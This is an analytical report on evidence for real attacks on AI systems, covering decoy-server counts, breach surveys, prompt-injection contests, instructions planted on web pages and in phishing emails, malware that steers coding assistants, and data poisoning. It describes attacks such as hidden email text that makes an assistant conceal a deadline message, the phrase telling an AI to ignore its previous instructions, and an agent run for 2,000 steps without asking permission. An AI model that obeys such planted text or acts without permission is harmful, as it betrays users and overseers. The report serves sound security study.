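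Activists who object to military AI have often had more effect without hacking. Microsoft employees and outside campaigners protested for months against the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud. After *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services in September 2025, which gave the campaigners part of what they wanted. A break-in would have been riskier for the activists and probably easier for the military to recover from.

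### Arguing from Ukraine's power grid

Where no attacks have been documented, some writers argue by analogy. In Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), US Army Reserve Captain Scott Pleasants compares military AI to Ukraine's electricity grid. In October 2022, Sandworm used a substation's own control software to open circuit breakers while Russia was firing missiles at Ukrainian cities. Pleasants argues that Russia could attack AI the same way, by patiently studying a system and then using its own logic to disrupt it.

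In one example from the essay, an intruder targets the software that distributes work among thousands of graphics processors. The intruder could falsely report that overheated machines were nearly idle. The software would then send them more work, and engineers might mistake the result for a cooling fault.

Sandworm has shown that it will prepare for months to disrupt a system that matters in war, and that it can combine a cyberattack with missile strikes. Russia would therefore probably be willing to attack a military AI system if it became as important as a power station.

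Pleasants goes well beyond this when he writes that "the methodology is the same" and that American defence AI is more exposed than Ukraine's grid was in 2014. He doesn't measure either system's exposure, and cites no documented attack on a military AI system. Sandworm also had a clear reason to attack the grid, because blackouts immediately affect millions of people. An intruder who controls the software that schedules a data centre's work could usually do damage more simply by deleting the jobs. Causing a hidden cooling problem would be worth the trouble only if secrecy mattered more than speed.

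Pleasants also argues that copying a model by querying it leaves no obvious forensic trace. But Anthropic relied on traces such as shared payment methods and request metadata when it accused three Chinese companies of doing this. A military might miss the same signs if nobody checks its logs.

### Secrecy, absence and missing records

Secrecy can explain a lot of the missing evidence. An army that admits an enemy fooled its sensors tells that enemy that the trick works. Suppose that each attack on a military AI system has a 5% chance of becoming public, and that the chances are independent. The probability that every attack stays secret is then

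0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% for ten attacks

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% for 50 attacks

With these invented figures, having no public record of an attack would be unsurprising if there had been ten attacks and quite surprising if there had been 50. But the attacks' chances of becoming public aren't independent, because a single classification rule could hide all of them. The lack of a public record is therefore weaker evidence against 50 attacks than it would be if the chances were independent.

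Defence bodies disclose some attacks, especially when publicity helps potential victims protect themselves. Ukraine warned Delta's users while it was at war, and five governments published their analysis of Sandworm's malware. If attackers were frequently poisoning or hijacking military AI, similar warnings would probably have appeared by now, and activists would have announced their successes.

A third possibility is that nobody is keeping a proper record. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD (2026)*, the law firm Wiley notes that no federal programme comprehensively tracks AI incidents or vulnerabilities. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence authorisation act would create such a programme at the Pentagon. Staff and contractors could report an AI system that causes harm, works outside its approved limits or suddenly performs much worse.

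The draft defines an incident broadly, which would burden contractors but help to find attacks. When a drone's camera misses a tank, the crew may assume the camera is faulty. If 30 crews reported the same failure near the same enemy unit, an analyst might recognise deception. The public might still never hear about it, because the draft protects classified reports.

The balance between these explanations probably depends on the type of attack. States have strong reasons to spy on military AI in peacetime and to hide their success, so secrecy is a good explanation for the lack of known spying cases. But a state that knows how to blind an enemy's targeting software gains little by doing so in peacetime, and may lose the method once the victim repairs the flaw. There may be few known cases of sabotage largely because few states have yet had a reason to try it.

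## Counting attacks: decoy servers, responders' caseloads and surveys

The lack of known attacks on military AI is hard to interpret, partly because nobody knows how often attackers hit AI systems of any kind. Comparing how often they hit different kinds of system requires a count of attacks and a count of the systems they could have hit. Most published figures cover only the attacks, and their definitions of an attack range from a program sending the word "hi" to a theft that costs millions of dollars.

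### Fake model servers

GreyNoise, a company that tracks who is scanning the internet, ran decoys that imitated Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Its *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Just two internet addresses produced 80,469 of these sessions, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December.

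Whoever used these two addresses was looking for badly configured proxies that would give strangers access to commercial models. They tried more than 73 model endpoints (the points where software connects to a model), covering every major developer. They asked harmless questions that were unlikely to set off an alarm, such as how many states the United States has. An answer shows that a model is running and may help to identify it.

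The questions can't establish a motive, because a researcher might ask the same ones. GreyNoise had already seen attempts to exploit more than 200 other flaws from the same two addresses, and concluded from this history that a professional attacker was building a list of targets. This is a reasonable inference, but attackers often rent their servers, so somebody else may have made some of the earlier attempts.

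GreyNoise judged a smaller campaign differently, as probably the work of security researchers and people who earn rewards for reporting flaws. The operators tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers, which would confirm that a flaw worked, and such researchers commonly test servers this way. The traffic came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of it shared one technical fingerprint, so the operators were probably using the same tool. A burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas made GreyNoise suspect that they were pushing the limits of acceptable research. Some of the 91,403 "attack sessions" therefore probably came from people who wanted to get flaws fixed.

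### One scanner in two studies

In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a decoy that their employer, Pillar Security, ran at about the same time. It imitated a carelessly configured AI server and received 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. Some came from the resale operation that gave the study its name.

The operation had three parts. Automated scanners found AI servers that were open to the internet. Somebody tested these servers, typically two to eight hours later, by trying placeholder keys and checking which models responded and how well. A website called silver.inc resold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40–60%. Its administration page displayed the message "Hiii I'm Hecker", which gave the researchers an alias for the operator.

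The address that did the testing was also one of the two main addresses in GreyNoise's count, with 30,514 sessions. Adding the two studies together would therefore count the same scanner twice. Defused, another company that runs decoys, had reported similar probing a day before GreyNoise did, according to *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*. The three companies' warnings, all issued within a month, may largely describe the same people's activity rather than a wave of separate attacks.

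The overlap does help identify a motive. GreyNoise could only say that somebody was making a list of targets, while Cohen and Fogel connected one of the addresses to a shop that sells access. The connection isn't certain, because the shop and the tester used the same hosting company, which may have other customers. But a reseller has an obvious reason to check which model each of thousands of servers runs.

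The 35,000 sessions came from more than one campaign, though news coverage sometimes attributes them all to Bizarre Bazaar. By late January, 60% of the decoy's traffic came from a separate campaign that was looking for tool servers, which use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect a model to files, databases and other programs. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between the two campaigns. They think the second attacker wanted a way into companies' internal networks, because an exposed tool server can provide one, but they saw the attacker only looking for these servers.

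### Newer decoys for gateways and agents

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, set up decoys that included Ollama servers, LiteLLM gateways and the OpenClaw agent. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* covers 22 February to 3 June 2026. Its figures show how much a ranking can depend on what is counted.

| Activity | Requests | Internet addresses | Requests per address |
|---|---|---|---|
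| Checking whether a server is alive | About 60,000 | 235 | About 255 |
| Reading its list of models | About 31,000 | About 1,000 | About 31 |
| Asking the model to identify itself | 446 | 57 | About 8 |

Requests to check whether a server was responding were about twice as common as requests to read its list of models, but about four times as many addresses read the list as checked for a response. The number of addresses is the better guide to how many people are involved, though one attacker can use many addresses and several attackers can share one.

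A few programs can send most of the requests. One address sent "hello" about 23,000 times to 31 models on the fake gateway while trying 40 different keys. Another sent "Hi" 2,619 times to each of eight models, for a total of 20,952 requests. If both sets are among the 60,000 requests, these two addresses sent nearly three-quarters of them.

Zenity's researchers argue that the requests point to a malicious campaign, partly because other security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. That evidence is more convincing than the other two reasons they give, the volume of requests and "the absence of verified intent". Unverified intent is not evidence of malice, and a badly written research tool could easily send too many requests.

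Attempts to break in are better evidence of motive than greetings. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its decoys. Almost 3,000 of them, from more than 20 addresses, were aimed at stealing the fake gateway's master key and its keys for AI providers. In a separate campaign, attackers began exploiting another flaw in LiteLLM within five days of its disclosure on 10 April, and sent nearly 600 requests from eight addresses over six weeks.

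Other intruders used the decoys as free computers. One group ran a main agent with five helpers through a decoy after using up its own paid credits, and its error logs showed that it kept the stolen connection as a backup. Another attacker used a decoy to run Strix, an AI agent that tests websites for weaknesses, against a real French online shop. The agent's instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. This attacker used the AI server as a base for attacking someone else, and the server's owner would have looked like the culprit.

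*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, gives no totals but describes attackers who knew the software well. Some took LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because no file contained it. Others installed cryptocurrency miners, one of them hidden in a folder named to look like part of Claude Code. A few tried prompt injection. Wiz also saw intruders check which company's model was behind a gateway, which would help them decide whether to steal its key or just use the model.

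Real break-ins suggest that this behaviour also occurs outside decoy servers. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes target* (2026) describes attackers who entered through an exposed LiteLLM gateway, collected keys and database contents, and installed a cryptocurrency miner. Attackers in these cases both stole AI access and mined cryptocurrency, though Google's forecast that criminals will come to prefer stolen AI access to mining may be right in the long run.

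### Why decoys see scanners and miss spies

A decoy records an attacker only if the attacker stumbles on it. There are roughly 3.7 billion usable internet addresses of the older and more common type. Suppose a scanner tries a random 1% of them and a security company has decoys at 100. The chance that the scanner touches at least one decoy is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A scanner that tries every address will find a decoy server. Spies who want a particular university's email target that university directly and have almost no chance of touching a decoy. Decoys would therefore record far more scanners than spies even if the two groups were equally large.

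Careful attackers can also avoid decoys. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found that over half of the computers with an open Ollama server were in one part of Amazon's network, and that some of them might be decoys. One sign was an implausible number of unrelated services on the same machine. Censys, which maps what is connected to the internet, had already labelled one such machine a honeypot. Cohen and Fogel believe that Bizarre Bazaar's operators searched Censys' data for targets, so a more cautious thief could use the same data to spot likely decoys.

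Decoys are a limited guide to popular targets, mainly because researchers choose what to imitate. Many of the attacks in the 2026 studies were on LiteLLM, and both Zenity and Wiz had put out fake LiteLLM gateways. A company that put out only fake medical image readers could have recorded attacks only on those. LiteLLM probably is a favourite target, because it holds many keys and criminals have broken into real copies of it. But to rank it against other software, researchers would need to run equal numbers of equally visible decoys for each product and count attackers rather than requests.

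### What responders see

Investigators who respond to break-ins see real victims, including those an attacker chose carefully. Among companies that do this work, Mandiant gives the clearest statement of how much AI-specific attacks matter, in *AI risk and resilience* (9 March 2026). The report describes the most pressing problems as "rarely novel 'AI-specific' attacks like model theft" and more often basic failures, such as not knowing which AI tools staff use or who can open which files.

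For this part of its report, Mandiant drew on a year of assessing clients' AI systems, modelling threats to them and running workshops on detection, rather than on a count of incidents. The clients had asked for advice, and most had not necessarily suffered an attack on their AI. The statement is therefore good evidence of where companies are weak, but only indirect evidence of what attackers do.

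Leaders at one Mandiant client worried about model theft and poisoned training data, and told their security team to prepare for both. The client had no model to steal or training data to poison, because its application sent its questions to another company's model. In another case, Mandiant found that developers had been saving chatbot conversations in users' browser history, where a thief could read them without accessing the company's servers.

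Mandiant divides organisations into those that use other companies' models as they are, those that connect such models to their own data and tools, and those that train models. Most are in the first two groups, so theft of weights would be rare even if attackers badly wanted them. Mandiant's finding therefore provides little evidence about the risk to the minority that train models, which includes the companies whose models criminals held for ransom.

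Mandiant's actual casework is much larger, at more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Attackers most often got in by exploiting software flaws (32%), followed by deceiving people over the phone (11%). Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. That remark is mainly about attackers who use AI, so it doesn't show how often attackers target AI systems. The number of hours doesn't show this either, because one difficult case can take as long as a hundred simple ones.

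Mandiant's responders have, however, seen attackers steal credentials for AI applications. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from another security company that investigates break-ins, also describes the credentials around companies' AI services as a target, citing the theft of Drift's tokens. Both accounts fit the cases that Google's investigators described in November.

Caseloads also lag behind events, especially for espionage. The median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 cases had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed. For espionage the median was 122 days, which excludes spies nobody has found. A year's cases will therefore include most of that year's easily noticed criminal attacks but miss many of the spies.

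### Verizon's 22,000 breaches

Verizon's annual breach report pools cases from almost a hundred organisations, including insurers and police forces, so no single company's customers dominate it. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents between October 2024 and November 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. With this many cases, chance has very little effect on the results. But the main AI findings come from separate datasets and measure things other than attacks on AI systems.

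Verizon studied 793 attackers with Anthropic and found that the median attacker sought AI help with 15 different techniques, according to Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026). If Anthropic found these attackers through their use of its own models, all 793 were AI users, so the median can't show what share of attackers use AI.

Verizon also looked at "shadow AI", the use by staff of AI services their employer hasn't approved. It examined 858,440 events in which monitoring software caught employees sending data to AI tools, most often source code. These employees weren't attacking anything, and most of them probably just wanted to finish their work. But their prompts are stored outside their employer's control, and thieves have taken similar stored prompts from AI suppliers.

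Verizon's figures on motive cover breaches of every kind, so they are useful mainly as a baseline. In manufacturing, which would include the aircraft parts maker, 87% of breaches had a financial motive and 15% involved espionage, with some counted in both groups. Espionage was involved in 21% of breaches in education but only 2% in health care. Yet UNC6508 spent two years in a medical research institution. The 2% includes only breaches that were discovered, and a stolen laptop counts the same as two years of copied email, so a hospital that ignored espionage because of that figure would be taking a real risk.

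Verizon also found that exploited software flaws had become the most common way in, at 31% of breaches, while credential abuse had fallen to 13%. This corrects the prediction about low-effort methods, which left out ordinary software flaws like those used in the attacks on LiteLLM decoys. The prediction's main point still holds, because exploiting a bug in a gateway is not a calculated attack on a model.

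### IBM's one in five

IBM's annual survey covers attacks on AI systems. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that more than 20% of organisations had suffered a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the figure as 21%.

The denominator is 602 organisations that had all suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. So about 126 of them reported an attack on their AI. This doesn't mean that a fifth of all companies had one. If, say, a tenth of companies suffer a breach in a given year, and IBM's sample represents them well, then the share with an AI breach is

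0.10 × 0.21 ≈ 2%

The "one in four" in IBM's headline is the share of malicious breaches in which the attackers used AI. It is separate from the earlier figure, but the two are close enough that people will confuse them. The attackers' most common method was impersonating people with deepfakes, at 45% of such attacks.

A year earlier, IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) put the share at 13%, with another 8% of organisations not knowing whether they had suffered such a breach. With about 600 organisations in each survey, the rise from 13% to 21% is about twice what chance could easily produce. Attackers may have become more interested in AI, but companies also had much more of it by 2026, and some of those that didn't know in 2025 may have started checking for breaches.

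IBM's category is also broad. The law firm Baker Donelson describes it as covering the compromise of AI systems, training data or infrastructure. It could include the theft of a customer list from a badly configured cloud account that also ran a chatbot. The two most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud settings that left AI exposed (27%), or roughly 34 organisations each.

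IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) lists a different kind of attack, model inversion, as the most expensive, at an average of $6.07 million. In model inversion, an attacker works out private training data from a model's answers. This average may depend on a handful of companies, since there were only about 126 AI breaches in all. It is also unclear how a company would know that someone had reconstructed its data by asking the model questions, so some respondents may have used the label for simpler leaks.

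Wiz found that 90% of the cloud environments it examined ran AI software that their owners hosted themselves. If breached organisations are similar, most of them had some AI that intruders could have attacked, but only 21% reported an attack on it. The comparison is rough, because the two samples differ and some victims will have missed an attack, but most intruders don't seem to be after AI systems.

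### What "1 in 8" is a share of

HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders for its 2026 report on threats to AI. Its best-known finding is that AI agents account for more than 1 in 8 of the AI breaches that respondents reported. The figure is a share of breaches, not companies, so restating it as "one in eight companies has had an agent hacked" greatly inflates it.

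Even if it were a share of all 250 respondents, the figure would be imprecise. For a random sample of n people, the usual 95% range around a share p is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.125 and n = 250, the 95% confidence interval is 0.125 ± 0.041, or about 8% to 17%. Chance in sampling could account for a gap that large between the survey result and the true share.

The real range must be wider if the respondents reported fewer than 250 breaches. If they reported 80, for example, 1 in 8 is ten breaches, and the range is about 5% to 20%. If three people had remembered or classified an incident differently, the headline figure would have been 1 in 6 or 1 in 11.

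The formula is also valid only if HiddenLayer picked its respondents at random from all security leaders. Surveys like this usually recruit people who agree to take part, and those who have just dealt with an AI breach may be more willing to answer. A larger sample wouldn't correct this bias. Respondents must also decide what counts as an agent and as a breach, so some might report a breach when an agent emailed a file to the wrong person, even though no attacker was involved.

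HiddenLayer's commercial interest adds further doubt, even if the company didn't alter any answers, because a company that commissions a survey chooses the questions and which of dozens of results to put in the headline. IBM sells security products too, though the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out IBM's survey and has used much the same approach for years.

### Three rankings of the same attacks

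| Kind of count | Targets near the top | Attackers it finds | Attackers it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Gateways and model servers left open to the internet | Resellers, cryptocurrency miners, researchers | Anyone who picks a victim by name |
| Responders' cases | Credentials and cloud accounts that give access to AI | Criminals who cause noticeable losses, and some spies, late | Quiet thieves, and thieves whose victims call nobody |
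| Surveys | Connected APIs, applications and plug-ins, and cloud settings | Mostly unidentified | Anyone the respondents never noticed |

Some of the disagreement comes from labels. Suppose the aircraft parts maker leaves a LiteLLM gateway open to the internet. A reseller's scanner finds it, somebody takes the keys, and the company gets a bill for $300,000. A decoy study would record the same scanner as thousands of requests to a model server. Mandiant's investigators might record a case of stolen credentials. The company's security chief might tell IBM's researchers that it was a "cloud misconfiguration" or a "compromised API", and either answer would be fair. Thefts like this could therefore lead the three sources to rank different targets first.

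The rest comes from which attackers and victims each method captures. Mass scanning fills the decoys' logs because it takes little effort, and most of it leads to nothing. Responders see fewer attacks, but those attacks succeeded and did harm. A survey can reach victims who never called a responder, but it relies on their memory and their definitions.

In all three kinds of count, attackers mostly go for the keys, software and accounts around a model. This is decent support for Google's view of where attacks fall, since the counts have different weaknesses. But all three would miss a rival who copies a model by asking it questions. None of the exchanges Anthropic found in its logs would have reached a decoy or prompted a call to Mandiant. The counts would also miss an army that fooled an enemy's image recognition.

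The counts are weakest as evidence of whether attackers prefer large organisations or defence bodies. Scanners often query a server about which model it runs without any information about who owns it, so much of the traffic in decoy studies reflects no preference. Researchers could test for one by making some decoys look like a defence ministry's servers and others like a small shop's, then comparing how many attackers went beyond the initial query.

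## Tests of AI systems compared with attacks found in use

Prompt injection, data poisoning and evasion hardly appear in those counts, although researchers succeed at all three in tests. Real attacks may be rare because they take too many resources outside a laboratory, or because attackers have easier ways to get what they want. They may also be common, but victims don't notice or report them.

### Contests to hijack AI agents

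*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. About 3.4% of these attempts against 22 leading models succeeded, more than 62,000 in total. Instructions hidden in material the agent would read worked 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed to the agent directly. Both averages must come from a narrower count than all 1.8 million attempts, since both are above 3.4%.

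*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest that concentrated on hidden instructions. In one scenario, a user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox, and has to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant's reply also gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

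In this contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but not Google, helped write the paper, though contestants didn't know which model they were attacking.

A rate of 0.5% sounds safe until an attacker tries repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

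1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Contestants' chances of success varied a lot between tasks. They made about 12,000 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, but never in the other 24.

The contestants also had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They could read the whole conversation, knew which action they had to make the agent take, and saw how it responded to each attempt. A stranger who emails the aircraft parts maker's assistant doesn't know what its tools are called and may never find out why an attempt failed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for this kind of single attack, and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

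An attacker can recover some of these advantages by practising on another model. When the researchers reran successful attacks against other models, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked only on weak models rarely succeeded against strong ones.

Newer models can be much harder to fool. In the same reruns, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this difference is because contestants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced many of the contest's models, so the rates are better evidence of a widespread weakness than of how often an attack would work now.

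### Instructions planted on web pages

Hidden instructions on public web pages are unusually easy to study because researchers can search for them without waiting for a victim to report an attack. Google, Palo Alto Networks, and Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) have all searched web pages, while Microsoft (2026) looked at links in email.

| Searchers | Where they looked | What they found | Apparent aims |
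|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus two catalogues of internet servers | 15,387 instructions | Mostly disrupting or deterring AI crawlers |
| Google | Archives of the public web | No total published | Mostly pranks, self-promotion, guidance for AI summaries and deterring crawlers |
| Palo Alto Networks | Web pages seen by its security products | No total published | Nonsense answers (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%), passing AI content checks (9.5%), others |
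| Microsoft | AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic | 50 examples from 31 companies | All self-promotion |

In the broadest part of their search, Khodayari and colleagues found instructions for AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site owners had written more than three-quarters of all the instructions. The most common wording tells an AI to ignore its previous instructions and return random numbers. The researchers class this as offensive, but an owner who puts it on their own site is probably trying to spoil the data for companies that copy the site without asking.

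Clearly harmful aims were rare. Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions were attempts to steal data, and another 157 were commands to do things such as delete a database. Together they make up at most 1.1% of the total, and some will have been jokes.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these instructions, reports that a far higher share of them are destructive. It doesn't explain how representative its pages are, and it grades each instruction by the action requested, whether or not any AI would obey. A hidden comment telling any AI that reads the page to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even on a hobbyist's website.

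One example from Palo Alto Networks does look like serious crime. In December 2025 the company found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" containing 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad checker approve the page. The scammer had an obvious motive, since an approved advertisement reaches potential buyers. The company knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad checker.

Google saw a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. Without a total, this could mean a few more pages or thousands more. The examples were unsophisticated, and Google didn't find many of the stronger techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found harmless and malicious instructions.

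The attackers in Microsoft's study were ordinary businesses, including one that sold security products. They put buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" on their websites, and some sent similar links by email. Clicking one opened the person's own AI assistant with a request already filled in, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. A finance director who clicked one might get a biased recommendation months later.

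Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions they had found would work. They gave 13 models 100 pages, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models did so 4.2% of the time and the commercial closed models 0.6%. These models had no tools, so the test can't show what an agent with access to a mailbox would do.

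The best explanation for the small number of serious attacks planted in web pages is their low expected reward. Google points out that, until recently, an AI that obeyed a planted instruction often couldn't reliably carry out a harmful action. An attacker also has little control over which AI reads a public page, and so over what there is to steal. Neither cost nor underreporting explains the small number, since hiding a sentence in a page takes almost no money or effort and these researchers didn't rely on victims to report attacks. Google expects attacks to grow as agents become more capable and as attackers automate their own work.

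Targeted attacks may still go undetected. The searches relied on known phrases, and a malicious site could show its instructions only to AI agents. Searches of public pages would also miss instructions inside a contract emailed to one company. In June 2025, the security company Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that could have let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected.

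### Emails written for two readers

Criminals have a clearer use for hidden text in phishing emails, which many companies now screen with AI. The email has to fool the filter into letting it through and then fool a person into clicking. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection their employer, Sublime Security, sees in email is an attempt to mislead AI filters.

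Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* describes two of the campaigns. One hid text from real Adidas newsletters in a fake cloud-storage warning, and the other hid a romantic story in a message about health insurance. The scammers added the hidden text so that the filter would classify the emails as marketing or fiction. Sublime found such attacks in less than 1% of the traffic it saw.

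Sublime calls both campaigns prompt injection, but the hidden text contained no instructions for the filter. Both campaigns are better described as evasion, and spammers were padding messages with innocent words long before anyone used language models to read email. Scholten and Filar's June example is closer to prompt injection, because its hidden text imitates the internal notes of an AI assistant in a web browser. They think the scammers wanted the filter to treat those notes as its own. The scammers may instead have copied the text by accident from an AI tool they were using.

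These cases support the idea that reward matters more to attackers than difficulty. Scammers already make money from phishing emails that reach their targets, so it is worth adding hidden text that gets a few more through. But Sublime mostly sees attempts that its own product recognised, so successful ones would be the hardest to count.

### What lies behind CrowdStrike's 90 organisations

CrowdStrike (2026), a large security company, announced that attackers had exploited AI tools at more than 90 organisations "by injecting malicious prompts". This figure suggests that prompt injection is already a major cause of break-ins, and a reader could easily take it to mean 90 separate attacks on company chatbots.

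CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes a supply-chain attack from August 2025, in which somebody published tampered versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. The malware looked for an AI coding assistant on the developer's computer, such as Claude or Gemini, and told it to search for files worth stealing. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malware.

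The figure therefore counts customers with the malware, including any whose AI assistant refused to help or who had no assistant. The malware was also already running on the computer and could give the assistant orders just as the computer's owner would, so the attacker didn't need to sneak an instruction past anyone.

Researchers at Wiz could check how well this worked because the malware posted what it stole in public folders on GitHub. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that only about half of the victims had one of the AI assistants. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and some assistants searched only the folder containing Nx. The AI step stole data in under a quarter of cases. If CrowdStrike's customers were similar, it would have stolen data from fewer than 23 organisations.

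The malware's ordinary code was much more productive than its AI step. It copied access tokens and other secrets directly, and exposed those of more than 1,700 users. The AI step took 20,000 files, in which Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* also reports that the AI instructions were not very effective in separate tests.

The Nx case is good evidence that attackers are experimenting with victims' AI assistants, but it suggests even more strongly that they still have easier ways to steal passwords. CrowdStrike takes a similar view elsewhere in its report, where it says that techniques such as hiding text in phishing emails have not yet worked consistently at scale.

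### The test of McKinsey's assistant

Tests on working company systems are rarer than contests, and usually become public only if the tester wants publicity. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, which sells automated security tests, used its own AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, within two hours the agent could read and change Lilli's main database without a password.

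The agent attacked Lilli through SQL injection, without having to fool its model. In this decades-old kind of attack, a website passes an attacker's text to its database as part of a command. CodeWall says the agent could reach data that included 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 728,000 files.

In a statement on 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It said it had investigated with the help of an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else had accessed client data.

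The two accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. CodeWall mostly counted what its agent could have taken, and says it limited its access to what it needed to confirm the flaws. BeyondMachines reports that independent analysts wondered whether the figures counted records that CodeWall had retrieved or just rows in a database. According to SmarterX, a source close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that CodeWall had accessed only the names of the files, and that the files themselves were stored elsewhere.

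CodeWall's own figures give some reason for caution about its total of 46.5 million chat messages. It says that Lilli processed more than 500,000 prompts a month. With one answer per prompt, that makes about a million messages a month, so reaching the total would take almost four years. Lilli had launched in 2023, at most a little over three years earlier. People may have used it more than CodeWall's round number suggests, or the total may include records not normally counted as chat messages.

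The break-in CodeWall reported probably happened, since McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability. CodeWall also told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and amended its article before publication. This makes serious exaggeration less likely, but it doesn't mean McKinsey endorsed every figure.

Lilli's standing instructions were in the same database. An intruder who could change them might have altered the advice Lilli gave to tens of thousands of consultants, which is more control than most prompt injections would provide. An ordinary web flaw was the easier way to attack this system. A test at one company isn't enough to establish how common such flaws are, but it fits the argument that attackers will try easy methods first.

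The case also shows why public reporting could be incomplete. CodeWall had a product to advertise and published its results nine days after the test. A spy who found the same flaw would have kept it secret, and McKinsey might have had no reason to investigate.

### How few documents can poison a model

To poison a language model, an outsider has to plant text where its developer will collect training data. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study in October 2025 of how much text this takes. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in documents designed to make each model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 of these documents, but did not work reliably with 100.

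Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models safer. But the largest model in the study learned from about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents contained only about 420,000:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The smallest model learned from less than a twentieth as much text as the largest, but needed about as many bad documents. All the models were small compared with leading ones, and gibberish is easy to teach. The researchers did not know whether the result would hold for much larger models or for sabotage more useful to an attacker, such as making a model write insecure code.

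Planting the text can be cheap. Nicholas Carlini and other researchers calculated in 2023 that they could have controlled 0.01% of some popular image datasets for $60 by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still pointed to. So cost alone is a poor explanation for the lack of known attacks.

Organisations have confirmed attempts to poison simpler models. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's spam filter. They reported huge numbers of spam messages as harmless, hoping the filter would learn from the reports.

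No developer of a large language model is known to have publicly confirmed that an outsider planted a backdoor in its training data. In the nearest case, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It later sued the intern for about $1.1 million. The intern allegedly tampered with code, which is not data poisoning in the usual sense.

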